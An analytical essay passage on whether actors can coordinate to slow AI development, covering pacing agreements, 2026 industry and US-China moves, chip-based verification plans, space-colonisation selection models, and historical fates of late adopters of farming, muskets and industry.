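Law, defence and goodwill all leave a faster rival free to keep growing, so some writers would rather limit the rival's speed. An actor that goes slowly loses part of its share only because somebody else is going faster. If every serious rival kept to the same pace, a cautious country could keep its place in the ranking, though it would still wait longer for the technology's benefits, such as new medicines. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a recent proposal for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly, so that each could make its systems safe without fearing that the other would cut corners and race ahead.

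Both sides have to want such a deal, and in Wei Dai's game with the dangerous button, only the cautious player would. If an agreement removed the button, each player would have a 50% chance of winning. The cautious player's expected value would then be 2.5, more than the 2 it gets by conceding. But the reckless player would refuse, because its expected value would fall to 1.5 from the 3 it gets when its opponent concedes.

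The result changes if the cautious player values its rival's victory at only 1. The cautious player would then press the button, and the reckless player would get nothing. Removing the button would raise the reckless player's expected value from 0 to 1.5 and the cautious player's from 1.8 to 2, so both would agree to remove it. With these numbers, a reckless rival agrees to go slowly only if it believes the other side would otherwise race. A country that everyone expects to hold back anyway therefore has little to offer a rival in return for slowing down.

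### One authority over the pace

Bostrom's remedy for harmful competition is a singleton, a single top authority that would enforce a common pace more completely than any treaty. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that it could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. It could therefore share out unclaimed resources before anyone raced for them.

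A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could also be something other than a government, such as a superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise stays out of sight, or a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment, which gives everyone else a reason to join.

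Bostrom thinks life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, but he warns that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. At present, a country with disastrous policies may lose people to emigration or fall behind its neighbours, whose success gives reformers something to copy. A common pace would weaken this pressure to reform, including on societies that are slow because of bad government.

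### Spending a lead

Without an agreement, an actor that wants to wait needs to be ahead already. A leader n months ahead can stop for up to n months before a rival catches up, provided its rivals don't speed up. Slowing down gains the same time as stopping. If a leader six months ahead works at half speed, its rival draws level after 12 months. In those 12 months, the leader makes the progress it would have made in six at full speed, so it gains six months for safety work.

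More generally, a lead of L months lasts L/(s − r) months, where s is the rival's speed and r is the leader's, both as multiples of normal speed. If the rival doubles its speed, a six-month lead lasts three months when the leader stops and four when the leader works at half speed. A rival might well speed up, because a leader that has stopped is easier to copy, and its impatient researchers may leave for a competitor.

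An AI company that slows down alone has little time before its rivals catch up. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a leading company that is between one and 12 months ahead, and even freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by how much time they allow. A company relying on its own lead has two to nine months, and the US government might secure one to three years. Strong international cooperation could allow ten years, because rivals who had also agreed to wait would not be catching up.

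A leader can use its lead only once. If it uses all of it on caution, it enters the next dangerous stage level with its rivals and gives up any chance of outgrowing them. An actor that is already behind has no lead to use, so it will fall further back if it waits, unless others wait too.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied similar reasoning when it rewrote its safety policy in February. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

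In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about the automation of AI research. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace. They left open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down.

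Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

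On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which asked Congress to require safety audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

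Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. The delay was expensive, but it was shorter than most of the leads that Greenblatt considers, so it is weak evidence that a company would let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety.

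David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big companies can afford fixed costs that startups can't. Latecomers have a related reason to worry, since leaders who set a common pace while they are ahead may never let them catch up.

President Trump has refused to slow down. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle SI", his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes him as saying that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

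His government has nevertheless begun talks with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each country warn the other about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

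After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these measures would limit how fast either country develops AI. The United States also still restricts China's access to advanced chips, a way of protecting a lead that is hard to reconcile with an agreement to advance together.

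### What inspectors would have to establish

Rivals who don't trust each other need to know that they would catch a cheat. In an invented example, a country gets a benefit of 3 from an agreement that both sides keep, 4 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if it is caught and the race resumes. Cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of detection is at least one in three. If undetected cheating is worth 10, the chance has to be at least seven in nine. Inspections therefore have to be much more likely to detect cheating when a secret lead could bring control of the world economy.

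The most detailed plan for such inspection comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's work. Both governments cap AI capabilities and raise the cap at the same time and rate.

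The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It thinks a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5%. That estimate depends heavily on how fast software improves. A computation that would occupy all of the original chips for a year would take the hidden ones about 67 years if software efficiency stayed constant. It would take about nine years if efficiency doubled every two years, and between five and six years if it doubled every year.

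Inspectors would therefore have to track research as well as chips. In the online discussion of the plan, one commenter feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the sharing of research and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn about any such algorithm, and each could run it secretly. The first commenter accepted that this would probably still be disastrous, and hoped only to gain time.

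A common ceiling on AI would not equalise economic growth either. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

Alexander thinks China might agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up its lead, which makes sense only if it considers the race itself very dangerous. He also doubts that any agreement would last indefinitely. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

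If the agreement collapsed, a country that had kept to it might be behind one that had prepared to break it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would reduce this risk. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips. Or China could build its data centres in Canada and the United States could build its own in Mongolia, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

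### Agreeing before the first probes leave

Rivals on Earth can renegotiate a failed agreement, but in space there may be only a limited period in which they can enforce one. Hanson thinks this period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. At first, fast growth at home lets later forces overrun anyone who breaks the rules, but once growth and invention slow, later ships are no longer much better than earlier ones. The period ends when enough colonists with different aims are so far away and moving so fast that neither threats nor rewards from home can influence them.

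If a group leaves without permission at half the speed of light, and a government sends ships after it 20 years later at 90% of the speed of light, the ships overtake the group 45 years after it left, 22.5 light years from its starting point. If technology has stopped improving and both travel at the same speed, the ships never overtake the group while it keeps moving.

*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, predicts that a future world government might ban distant colonies because it could not supervise them. A single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo the ban. Supervising colonies would be no easier, because if each of 1,000 colonies had a 0.1% chance of breaking away for good, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. A successful ban would also leave the civilisation in a weak position if it ever met an expanding alien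 one, though Hanson expects no such meeting for about a billion years.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that remains more powerful than anything else in the new colony. This "nightwatchman" would enforce a short list of rules, including limits on racing for resources, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would have to be ready before the launch of the first probe that could win such a race, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up.

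The proposal would fix rules for an enormous region while people might still choose them badly, and a flaw shared by every copy would endanger every colony. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless there were strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the agreed rules.

### Technologies that people have left unused

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people do sometimes give up useful technologies, which sceptics of all these plans often deny. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Few scientists have tried to clone people or edit the genes of embryos, and China imprisoned one whose edited embryos became babies. Grace and AI Impacts also point to limits on nuclear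 power and the neglect of geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that somebody always builds whatever would be useful. They are weaker evidence about rivals in a race, because a country that did without a vaccine lost lives but didn't become vulnerable to its neighbours. A country could also wait a long time before responding to a rival that produced genetically enhanced children, because the children would take about 20 years to grow up.

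Biological weapons are a closer comparison. A 1972 convention banned them but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a very large weapons programme. The United States had already given up its programme and seems to have lost little as a result. It still had nuclear weapons, and Grace allows that biological ones may not be very useful.

The most famous example of military restraint is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in huge numbers. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then largely returned to the sword. The shoguns brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer guns, and the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

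Historians of Japan have challenged much of this story. David Howell describes how farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect crops from wild boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. The long peace may explain more than any rejection of the technology, because rulers with no wars to fight had little reason to buy or improve weapons.

Japan's guns fell far behind Europe's, but for two centuries this did the country little harm. The shoguns had ended the wars between Japanese lords, and no foreign power made a serious attempt at conquest. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate and the lords were soon buying and making modern guns.

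## What happened to late adopters in past transitions

Japan could neglect its guns because no strong power attacked it, but many other late adopters had more dangerous neighbours. Hanson claims that fast adopters displace and dominate slow ones, and the peoples who adopted farming, firearms and industry late are a test of that claim.

### Foragers who met farmers

About 4 million people lived by foraging when farming began. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that farming communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population. Those farmers might have been the foragers' descendants or newcomers who replaced them. Ancient DNA can help tell the two apart in Europe, because the farmers who spread there from what is now Turkey, starting around 6500 BC, differed genetically from the local foragers.

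Britain comes closest to Hanson's description. Farming arrived there around 4000 BC, about a thousand years after it reached the nearby continent. *Ancient Genomes Indicate Population Replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann et al., 2019) compared DNA from six British foragers and 67 early farmers. Most of the farmers' ancestry went back to the Aegean region. They also had some forager ancestry, but most of it came from earlier mixing on the continent. Britain's own foragers contributed little ancestry, except to a few people buried in western Scotland.

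Farmers and foragers mixed more in Spain and Portugal. Forager ancestry there rose from roughly a tenth among early farmers to about a quarter among later ones, so foragers or their children must have kept joining farming communities. Farmers and people who lived largely on freshwater fish both buried their dead in Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany. Bollongino and colleagues concluded in 2013 that the two ways of life had coexisted for about 2,000 years.

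In the eastern Baltic, foragers held out even longer. Jones and colleagues (2017) studied ancient genomes from Latvia and found no sign that early farmers from the south had moved in, although the local people had begun to make pottery. The locals kept fishing and hunting until about 2900 BC, when herders with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea arrived. By then, people in central Europe had been farming for over 2,500 years. The Baltic had a short growing season and plenty of fish, so farmers probably had little reason to want it.

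These percentages don't show how the British foragers disappeared. If 5,000 foragers had married freely into a population of 95,000 farmers, with no violence, they would still have contributed only 5% of later ancestry. Disease or killing could have produced the same figure. The DNA evidence therefore supports Hanson's claim about numbers in Britain better than it supports any claim that farmers took the land by force.

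Early farmers often had poorer diets, more infectious disease and shorter stature than foragers, according to *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an online essay about the harm that major technologies do at first. Farming spread because it fed more people per hectare, so a community of unhealthy farmers could outgrow a healthier band of foragers.

### Muskets in New Zealand

New Zealand's Musket Wars show the effects of a technological lead much more closely, because neighbouring peoples with similar societies acquired muskets a few years apart. Most of the fighting took place between 1818 and 1840. Ngāpuhi, an iwi (tribe) in the far north, traded with Europeans early and bought the most muskets.

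The first muskets gave Ngāpuhi no advantage. In about 1807, Ngāti Whātua warriors with traditional weapons ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi force armed with muskets, which were unreliable and slow to reload. Muskets were also expensive. In 1820, one cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to *Musket costs*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia. At that price, the 300 muskets that the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika acquired in 1821 would have cost 60,000 baskets of potatoes.

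Once Ngāpuhi had this many muskets, their early success helped them get more. Te Papa, the national museum, says they took captives and made them produce goods to trade for guns. This matches the selection argument's premise that gaining resources helps a group move even faster. Over the next few years Hongi Hika led large armies against iwi as far south as Rotorua, and the iwi's fortified settlements, called pā, could not keep him out.

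Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* estimates that around 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes, and Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, gives a similar figure. NZHistory, a government history website, puts the total population at perhaps 100,000. If both estimates are right, the wars killed the equivalent of about a fifth of the population over two decades. Many more people became slaves or refugees.

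The imbalance ended when the other iwi caught up. They bought muskets, learned to fire in controlled volleys and rebuilt their pā with trenches, firing positions and bundles of green flax to deaden enemy shot. By the 1830s most iwi were heavily armed, and nobody could expect a quick victory. NZHistory's *End of the wars* describes rivals looking for ways to make peace without losing face, partly with the help of Christian missionaries. The iwi were also exhausted and could no longer sustain fighting on that scale. Peace came after the iwi were equally armed, so this case gives little support to the hope that a leader will agree to restraint while it is still winning.

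Māori tribes (iwi) that were late to acquire muskets did not regain their lost land by catching up. The Native Land Court later ruled that tribal boundaries should be those of 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. A lead of little more than a decade therefore had a lasting effect on who owned land. Some iwi have since argued before the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, that muskets allowed others to acquire land unfairly.

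Muskets were only one cause of the wars. The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars followed Māori custom, often settled old scores and would have happened anyway, though muskets made them more destructive. She and James Belich both think the potato contributed more to the bloodshed than the musket did. Ritual required men to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow ordinary potatoes. Potatoes therefore freed warriors to fight for longer and gave them food to carry, so the iwi with the most muskets had also benefited from a new crop.

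The people who suffered most were the Moriori, pacifists who lived on the Chatham Islands, far to the east of New Zealand. Distance had protected them until European ships made the journey from the mainland possible. In 1835 two mainland iwi, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the islands and devastated them. The Moriori lost their protection because of a technology they had not chosen to adopt or reject.

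Equal weapons do not always bring peace. *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (Lee, Passivirta and Zentefis, 2026) argues that deadly weapons deter attacks where people expect to gain a lot by investing in their livelihoods. Where people expect to gain little, the risk of early death makes the future less valuable, and violence gets worse. The paper uses this theory to explain why guns brought escalating violence to West Africa and among Native American nations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It also describes the Comanche as fast adopters who destroyed their own advantage. They came to dominate the southern plains of North America with horses and guns, but their constant raids into northern Mexico ruined the prosperity on which their power depended.

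### European conquest before and after industry

By the time Māori had caught up with one another, a far stronger power was about to colonise them all. The economic historian Philip Hoffman reports in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, although Europe itself makes up only 8%. His figures leave out Antarctica and count former colonies such as the United States as European-controlled.

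Both numbers come from an earlier historian who gave no source for them, so Hoffman repeated the calculation. His result for 1914 was nearly the same, at 83% to 84.4%. For 1800 he got 36% to 51%, depending on how much of their claimed land in the Americas and Russian Asia Europeans really controlled. If the higher figure is right, Europeans would have gained 33 percentage points during the nineteenth century instead of 49.

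The date of the first figure, 1800, matters more than its exact size. The Industrial Revolution was then barely under way in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. Hanson's eras can't explain the conquests made by then, because the conquerors and many of the people they conquered still lived in farming economies.

Hoffman attributes European conquest to gunpowder technology, in which he includes guns, ships, fortresses, training and supply. Asian powers had access to the same weapons, and Hoffman's article *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* notes that gunpowder originated in China. He compares European rulers to contestants in a tournament, who fought so often that they kept getting better at using gunpowder. China and its neighbours adopted it early but improved it more slowly, which shows that a country can fall behind in a technology it invented.

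Disease is the main rival explanation for the conquest of the Americas. Smallpox and measles killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity, and smallpox struck the Aztec capital months before Hernán Cortés captured it. If disease was the main cause of their defeat, the Aztecs and Incas would have lost even to invaders with much worse weapons, and their defeat would be weak evidence about the effects of late adoption.

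Hoffman accepts that disease helped but doubts that it was enough. Smallpox also killed Cortés's local allies, and the surviving Aztecs still forced him to fight a three-month siege. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 167 men, then defeated an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Hoffman cites a demographic study which found that Native American populations would have recovered even from repeated epidemics if conquest had not driven people from their homes, forced them to work elsewhere and broken up families. Disease gave Europeans no advantage in Asia, yet the Portuguese captured the port of Malacca from defenders who outnumbered them nearly twenty to one.

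### Shares of world output since 1820

The pattern was different with industrialization, when late adopters lost an enormous share of world output but had much smaller losses of land or life. The economist Angus Maddison estimated countries' output back to 1820 and earlier, adjusting for price differences. The last row of the table uses recent International Monetary Fund estimates, which are based on different price measurements, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

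| Year | Britain | China | India | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 5% | 33% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| 1870 | 9% | 17% | 12% | 2% | 9% |
| 1913 | 8% | 9% | 7% | 3% | 19% |
| 1950 | 7% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 27% |
| 1973 | 4% | 5% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 2003 | 3% | 15% | 6% | 7% | 21% |
| 2025 | 2% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 15% |

China's share of world output fell by almost three-quarters between 1820 and 1913. By Maddison's figures, its economy grew by about 6% over the period while world output almost quadrupled, so nearly all of the fall in its share came from growth elsewhere. People in the slower economy of the earlier example got richer as their share fell, but income per person in China dropped by about 8%. A civil war, the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, killed something like 20 million people.

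India's output grew by about 80% over the same years while its share halved. In India's case, late adoption is hard to separate from foreign rule. The East India Company began to take over Bengal in 1757, before Britain had industrialised. Machine-made British cloth later ruined many Indian weavers, and a colonial government that answered to London was unlikely to protect them with tariffs. India came under foreign rule before it fell behind in industry, the reverse of the order that the displacement view would predict.

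Britain, the first country to industrialise, never produced much more than a tenth of world output. The United States overtook it within a century, and Britain's share is now smaller than it was in 1820. Britain's early start did not allow it to outgrow the rest, because other countries could hire British engineers and buy and improve British machines.

Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced about a quarter of world output in 1820 and 57% in 1950, passing the halfway mark that Davidson considers necessary for outgrowing everyone else. Under his formula, in which the larger economy always grows faster, their share should have kept rising. Instead, it had fallen to 43% by 2003. This is only a partial test of his argument, since these countries sold their technology widely and their growth did not keep accelerating, but it shows how much the spread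 of technology can reduce the leaders' share of output.

China's recovery is the best evidence in the table that late adopters can catch up. In 1820 China had about 37% of the world's people and 33% of its output, so its average income was a little below the world average. Today it has about 17% of the people and 20% of the output, which puts its average income slightly above. By this measure China has more than regained its old position, though the recovery took about 150 years to start. Maddison's early figures depend on very rough income estimates, especially for China, but no plausible correction would remove a fall and recovery this large.

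### Japan and China under threat

China and Japan were both late to industrialize, and both came under similar foreign pressure in the mid-1800s. Britain forced China to open more ports and give up Hong Kong in 1842, after the First Opium War. American warships reached Japan in 1853. Both countries had to sign treaties that limited their control over tariffs and over foreigners on their soil.

China's Qing dynasty tried to adopt Western technology. From the 1860s its officials built arsenals and shipyards, and in the 1880s they bought two German battleships that were more powerful than any ship in the Japanese navy. But provincial leaders ran many of these projects separately, and the central government collected little in taxes for a country of China's size.

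Japan's new leaders, who took power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor, changed the state as well as its weapons. Within five years they had abolished the lords' domains, introduced conscription and opened a railway. In the war of 1894 to 1895 Japan defeated China on land and at sea, then took Taiwan and a large payment in silver. Hoffman writes that by 1914 Japan was the only non-European power, apart from the United States, that would dare to stand up to Europe's armies and navies.

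By Maddison's estimates, Japan's economy at the time of the war was about a fifth the size of China's, and Japan's share of world output hardly changed between 1820 and 1950. Share of output was therefore a poor guide to whether a country could defend itself. China's much larger output did not protect it, while Japan was safer because it put its resources to effective military use. This fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that how intensively a country uses a technology matters more than when the technology arrives.

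China and Japan differed in more than technology. Japan was smaller and easier to govern, and it had avoided a civil war on the scale of the Taiping Rebellion. But China's size also helped it, because no foreign power could easily conquer all of it and each tried to stop the others from taking too much. China lost territory to Britain, Russia and Japan but remained a state.

Korea industrialised later than Japan, which annexed it in 1910, less than 60 years after its own humiliation by faster rivals. Dafoe's account of competition fits this sequence well. Japan industrialised to escape domination, then used what it had gained to dominate Korea.

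### States that disappeared

Korea is one of many cases of "state death", meaning a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, collected by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. According to Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. That is about 43 deaths, when her count included only about a third as many states as exist now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

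About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and nationalist resistance made a return more likely. Poland returned after more than a century off the map, and Korea regained its independence in 1945. The British foragers, however, had no descendants in a position to reclaim anything.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This tests the view that faster rivals displace late adopters only indirectly, because the data do not record who adopted technology late. Location mattered more than power, and buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Korea lay between Japan, China and Russia, so its position may explain its loss of independence just as well as its slow industrialisation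 does.

Trade alone gave little protection. African and Asian states that had signed commercial treaties with colonial powers, but hosted no embassies or consulates from them, were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted such missions. Britain signed treaties with Indian states including Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, but never set up diplomatic missions there and later took them over. This weakens the case that trade will lead a faster actor to respect a slower one's property. However, the colonial powers may have withheld diplomatic recognition from places they already intended to conquer.

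The standard list of states makes the past look safer for late adopters than it was. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, note that it omitted states without diplomatic relations with Britain and France, which left out whole regions. Using their own criteria, they identified 363 states since 1816. The number existing at one time fell from 134 in 1816 to a low in 1912. Conquest does not account for the whole decline, because some of these states joined others or took part in national unification.

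The number of known historical states has kept rising as researchers look beyond Europe. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) lists 482 states in a second version of the dataset. In *Before Colonization*, Butcher and Griffiths (2025) conclude that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and a review of the book in Asian Review of Books gives a figure of about 219 for 1820. Many of these states were in South Asia, Southeast Asia and West Africa, where European colonisers later destroyed large numbers of them.

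In Fazal's data, violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Poor countries stayed poor and sometimes fell further behind, but their neighbours rarely annexed them. This is the strongest historical support for the secure-holdings view. Fazal attributes the change mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter made explicit. Nuclear weapons also made great powers more cautious, and growing trade gave them access to resources without conquest. She warns that the norm survives only if other states enforce it, and describes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as the most serious challenge to it since the Second World War.

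Lemke, another political scientist, disputes how far this protection extended. In *How States Die* (2025), he counts "territorial contenders", which govern territory without diplomatic recognition, as well as recognised states. In his chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), he does not find the usual decline in deaths of recognised states after 1945 when he leaves out the developed world. Much of the decline may therefore have been in richer countries. But Lemke includes states that collapsed from within, such as Somalia in 1991, so his results don't show that conquest of poor countries continued at its old rate.

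### How widely people shared the gains

Hanson believes that each transition spread its gains more widely than the last. History supports him if the measure is who survived to benefit. British foragers left few descendants among the farmers, while most of the people in China and India whom industrial countries overtook have descendants in industrial economies today. World life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to more than 70. The peoples of the Americas and the Moriori are serious exceptions, although the expanding societies that harmed them were not yet industrial or had only a few industrial goods.

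Industrialization eventually made nearly everyone richer than their ancestors, but early adopters gained much more for a long time. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the income gap between Western countries and the rest grew almost fourfold between 1820 and 2000.

Even within the leading countries, benefits could take generations to arrive. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* suggests that farming lowered health and life expectancy for around ten thousand years, while the harmful phase of industrialisation lasted closer to a hundred. The essay's author asked ChatGPT for a wider list of transformations, then asked it about their early harms with a question the author admits was leading. A commenter on the essay pointed out that child labour and deadly cities were much older than factories. Vaccines and modern sanitation seem to have helped people almost at once, so a harmful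 phase is not inevitable.

### Whether AI belongs with these cases

These cases provide fewer independent tests than they seem to, because Hoffman's land figures, the deaths of Asian and African states and part of India's loss of share all describe the same European expansion. Farming provides more separate cases, since people invented it independently in several parts of the world. In Japan, for example, rice farmers from the mainland mixed with local foragers rather than replacing them completely, but the foragers contributed only about 10% to 20% of the ancestry of most Japanese people today.

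Writers also tend to choose cases in which late adopters fared terribly. Sweden and Denmark industrialised decades after Britain and are now richer per person, but writers rarely cite them as examples of late adoption. Displacement would look less common in a fair sample, which would include many such latecomers.

The surviving records are biased. Most accounts of Pizarro's victories come from Spanish writers, who had reason to stress how badly outnumbered their side was. According to NZHistory, early European settlers paid little attention to the Musket Wars because they wanted to tell a story about colonisation. Peoples who disappeared before anyone wrote about them may be known only from a few skeletons, and those who left no skeletons may not be known at all.

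Past transitions suggest different futures for late adopters of AI, depending on which one AI resembles. If AI resembles industrialization, late adopters can expect to lose share for generations but will probably survive and may recover. If it resembles muskets, they could lose land and lives to a rival with a ten-year lead before they catch up. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* raises the possibility that the right comparison is the appearance of a more intelligent species. The nearest human example is the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans reached Europe, though researchers still disagree about why. About 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals.

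AI systems may also need humans less than earlier fast adopters needed slower groups. Farmers married foragers, Ngāpuhi needed captives to grow potatoes, and European companies wanted Indian taxpayers and customers. Those relationships were often brutal, but they gave the stronger side some reason to keep the weaker side alive. That reason would disappear in an economy where machines could do all the work, and none of the historical cases involved such an economy.

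## Whether settling space selects for speed above all else

In most of the historical cases, the stronger side took land from people who already lived there. Most of space has no owner, as far as anyone knows, so a fast adopter could gain nearly all of it without displacing anybody. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) concluded that if nobody controlled who settled space, the outermost settled region of an expanding civilisation would eventually belong to colonists who cared mainly about staying at the frontier.

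Hanson used the selection argument to try to improve on astronomers' guesses about aliens. If colonists differ in what they want, those who want to expand fastest will reach new stars first, however rare they were at the beginning. Some astronomers had assumed that life spreads wherever it can, and others that any civilisation old enough to cross the galaxy would have lost interest in expanding.

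### How colonists spread from star to star

Hanson pictures space as a desert with "oases", such as stars, which he treats as all alike. A colony begins when a probe, or "seed", lands with enough equipment and information to build an industry from local materials. The colony grows until it can launch its own seeds, and the few that survive the journey start new colonies.

In Hanson's model, the first seed to reach an unoccupied star gets it, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Every colonist has the same technology, which has stopped improving. Colonies can act on their own preferences and pass them on, and colonization lasts for many generations. A slow adopter in this model therefore has the same technology as its rivals but uses it more slowly.

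The time between one generation of colonies and the next is

T = s + δ + x/v

Here s is how long a colony grows before it launches seeds, x is the distance a seed flies, v is its speed, and δ is the time it needs to stop and start work at a new star. The number of seeds a colony can launch is

N = (R − F)/C

where R is the resources it has gathered after s years, F is the fixed cost of a launching facility, and C is the cost of each seed. Many seeds fail on the way. If a colony has to launch A seeds to expect one survivor, then each successful landing leads to an average of

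G = N/A

successful landings in the next generation, as long as the stars ahead are free. A rises with distance. It also depends on the seed's speed and on its "hardness", h, which is how well it withstands dust and other hazards. Faster and harder seeds generally cost more.

The colonists at the edge are the ones who solve this problem:

choose x, T, v and h to maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

The ratio x/T is the average speed of advance, including time spent at stars. The condition G ≥ 1 means that each seed that lands leaves at least one successful descendant on average, so the lineage doesn't die out.

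An invented example shows how the two parts conflict. Seeds fly at half the speed of light and stop instantly, and half of the working seeds fail every five light-years. Colonies grow quickly after setting up their first factories, then slow down as the best materials run out. The distance in each row is the farthest that seeds can fly with an average of one survivor.

| Years at the star (s) | Seeds launched (N) | Distance in light-years (x) | Years per generation (T) | Speed of advance (x/T), as a share of light speed |
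|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 17% |
| 30 | 16 | 20 | 70 | 29% |
| 40 | 64 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| 60 | 128 | 35 | 130 | 27% |
| 100 | 256 | 40 | 180 | 22% |

Colonies that wait 40 years before launching seeds advance fastest. Those that wait 60 years launch twice as many seeds but fall another 31 light-years behind every thousand years. By the time their seeds arrive, the faster colonists have already taken the good stars. Luck might keep a slower lineage at the edge for a few generations, but not for thousands.

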